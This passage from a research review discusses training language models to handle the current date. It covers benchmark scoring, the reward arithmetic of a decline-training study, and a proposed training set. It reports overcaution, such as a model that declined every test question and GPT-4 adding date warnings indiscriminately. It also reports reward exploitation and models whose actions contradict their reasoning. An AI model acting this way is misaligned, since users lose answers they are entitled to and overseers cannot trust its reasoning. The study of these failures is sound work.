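Most of the improvement came with the second stage, which introduced gaps and ticks and raised the 32B model's average from 42 to 57. The third stage lowered it to 52, probably because examples that discourage needless reasoning also discouraged some necessary reasoning. The handwritten conversations then raised it to 65.

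In many TIMEBench scenarios, a reply passes if the model mentions the time anywhere, even only in its reasoning. Replies like those in Su and colleagues' study, which gave outdated advice after reasoning that the date had passed, could therefore pass. A reply can also count as successful despite a factual error. In one of Das's own examples, set six hours after a user went to see a Spider-Man film, the 4B model correctly treated the film as seen but placed the villain Doctor Octopus in the wrong earlier film.

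Das designed both the training and the test, and did not check whether the training made the models worse at other tasks, such as mathematics or programming. The large gains on backwards time and impossible dates are encouraging because the training did not cover those categories. Testing the trained models on TASC or on Su and colleagues' appointments would show whether they also give better advice.

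### Rewarding a model for declining

Other recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the higher-reward answers more likely. Much of it concerns reference dates. *TKG-Thinker* (2026) trains a model to look up facts at, before, after or between given dates. *Memory-T1* (2025) rewards a model for picking out the parts of earlier conversations that fit the time a question asks about. Neither trains a model to work out the present date.

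Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained a small Qwen model to decline questions that have no answer. Each question names a period and comes with a passage to read. For example, nobody was married to the actress Anna Karina in 1966, because she had divorced in 1965 and had not yet remarried. The reward for a reply is

- 1 for declining a question that has no answer
- up to 2 for answering a question that has one, depending on how closely the reply matches
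- 0 for declining a question that has an answer, or for answering one that has none

An answer earns a further half point for using the correct format. The rule gives no points for declining a question that has an answer, but the model sometimes did so anyway. After training on the original set, in which 12.4% of the questions had no answer, the model correctly declined 123 of the 322 unanswerable test questions and wrongly declined 228 of the 2,544 answerable ones. When the researchers raised the unanswerable share of the training set to 50%, the model declined all 2,866 test questions.

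The arithmetic of the reward helps to explain why. Let u be the share of questions without an answer, and a the share of the other questions that the model answers perfectly. Ignoring partial credit and the format reward, the average rewards are

- always declining: u
- always answering: 2 × a × (1 − u)

If u is 12.4%, answering earns a higher reward once a exceeds 7%, but if u is 50%, a has to exceed 50%. The model trained on the original mix reached only about 44%, and a model early in training does worse. Partial credit lowers the threshold somewhat, but declining everything is still an easy way to earn a good reward before the model has learned to answer.

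The skill also failed to carry over to other subjects, so a developer can't assume that training a model to be careful about one kind of question will make it careful about another. Before reinforcement learning on the dated questions, the model correctly declined to answer 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions on a general reading test, though it also declined about a thousand that it should have answered. After the training, it declined only 11 of the 1,531.

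### A synthesis: five kinds of training example

The design below combines these results. Nobody has published it as a method or tested it as a whole. It uses the model whose training text ends in December 2025, from the earlier estimate of the present year, and the invented governor whose term ends on 20 January 2027.

| Example type | Prompt | Reply to reward | Replies to penalise |
|---|---|---|---|
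| Date given | Date: 10 March 2027. "My passport expires on 1 May 2027. Does it have six months left?" | No, it has less than two months | "Yes", counted from the end of 2025; asking for the date |
| Date absent | No date and no clues. "What year is it?" | Probably 2027, though 2026 and 2028 are possible | "It is 2025"; "I can't know" |
| Date contradicted by memory | Date: 18 November 2026. The user pastes an article about a treaty signed that October and asks for a summary | A summary that accepts the date | Calling the article fake; confirming that the treaty exists |
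| Reference date in the past | Date: 10 March 2027. "Who was the American president on 1 July 2022?" | Joe Biden | Donald Trump; a warning that this may be out of date |
| Scheduled date passed | Date: 10 March 2027. "Draft a letter to the governor." | A letter with the name left open, and a note that the term ended in January | A letter to the old governor; an invented successor |

Each example should be paired with another that has the same wording but a different date. If the passport question is asked on 10 September 2026, the passport has more than seven months left, so the answer is yes. If the letter is written on 10 January 2027, the old governor is very probably still in office, so the letter can use her name with no warning. Without these pairs, a model could learn to add a warning to every letter to a governor without reading the date.

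When a training example contains no date, its label should come from the period in which people are expected to use the model. The real year during training is close to the cutoff, so marking replies against it will teach the model that no time has passed. If the labels follow the probabilities from the earlier estimate, 138 of 400 copies of the question have 2026 as the correct year, 171 have 2027, 74 have 2028 and 17 have 2029. With a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, the model earns the best average reward by giving those same probabilities. The labels have to change with every new cutoff, or the next model will learn the previous model's years. Some examples could also describe a model with a different cutoff and ask what date that model should estimate, so that the trained model practises the calculation instead of memorising "2027".

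The model should accept any plausible date after its training text ends. It should question an earlier date, such as March 2024, if it remembers later events, unless the user has clearly asked it to answer as of that date. The training set also needs some forgeries, such as an article reporting a major war in 2023 that never happened, because otherwise the model may learn to believe every article.

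Real material for this type is limited because a developer who fine-tunes a model a few months after its training text ends has only a few months of later news to use. For a conversation set in 2028, the developer has to invent the news, and a model may learn to recognise invented news as a sign of a training exercise. That could encourage the suspicion that Gemini 3 Pro showed. Developers should therefore use as many genuine articles as possible and keep the invented ones plain and varied.

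**Reference date in the past.** TAQA's lists of dated answers could supply thousands of questions about a past date. The useful ones have a different answer today. Zhao and colleagues' filter, which samples ten answers from the model, applies here. If none is right for the date asked about, the example should reward the nearest answer the model knows, with its year, or an admission that it doesn't know. Marking should check that the answer is right for the year it gives. For a question about the UK prime minister, "In 2020 it was Boris Johnson" is correct, but "In 2020 it was Liz Truss" is wrong even though she held the office later.

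The grader should read only the final reply or action, because a model can reason correctly and then do something else. Rewarding the model for mentioning the date in its reasoning would not correct this mismatch. Cheng and colleagues found the same problem in decisions about tools. A Qwen3 model's reasoning sometimes indicated that it could answer directly, but it called a tool anyway. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version, such contradictions caused 61% of the unnecessary calls.

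### Making needless caution expensive

A model can avoid many of the penalties in the table by adding a warning to every reply. To prevent this, the reward has to penalize unnecessary warnings, and the training set has to contain enough questions that don't need a warning.

The penalties from the earlier work email example show how the two interact. A needless date has a penalty of 1, an error has a penalty of 10, and attaching a date halves the penalty for an error. Suppose a remembered answer has a 99% chance of still being right if the question is stable and a 20% chance if it is changeable. The expected penalty for a plain answer is then 0.1 on a stable question and 8 on a changeable one. With a date, these become 1.05 and 5. The table gives the total penalty over 100 questions for three ways of answering.

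| Training mix | Never add a date | Always add a date | Add a date only to changeable facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 stable, 30 changeable | 247 | 224 | 157 |
| 5 stable, 95 changeable | 761 | 480 | 476 |

In the first mix, a model that always adds a date can reduce its penalty by 30% by learning when to leave it out. In the second, it can reduce its penalty by only 1%, so training barely rewards learning the difference. A developer who collects only questions about outdated facts would produce something like the second mix, and probably a model that adds date warnings even to facts that don't change, such as the boiling point of water. Zhou and colleagues' model declined every question once half its training questions had no answer, which suggests that this kind of overgeneralization can begin well below 95%.

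Developers have to find the right proportion of changeable questions by experiment. They could start near the mix of questions that people really ask and gradually add ones whose answers change, while measuring on a separate test how often the model adds a warning when the answer has changed and how often it does so when the answer can't have changed. If both rates rise together, the model is learning to add warnings whether or not the answer can change. GPT-4 had this problem in Zhang and Choi's test, where it added warnings almost indiscriminately.

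That separate test should use kinds of situations left out of the training, as Cheng and colleagues' test did. It should also include plain date arithmetic and time zones, since the models in *TIME* got worse at time zones while their average score rose.
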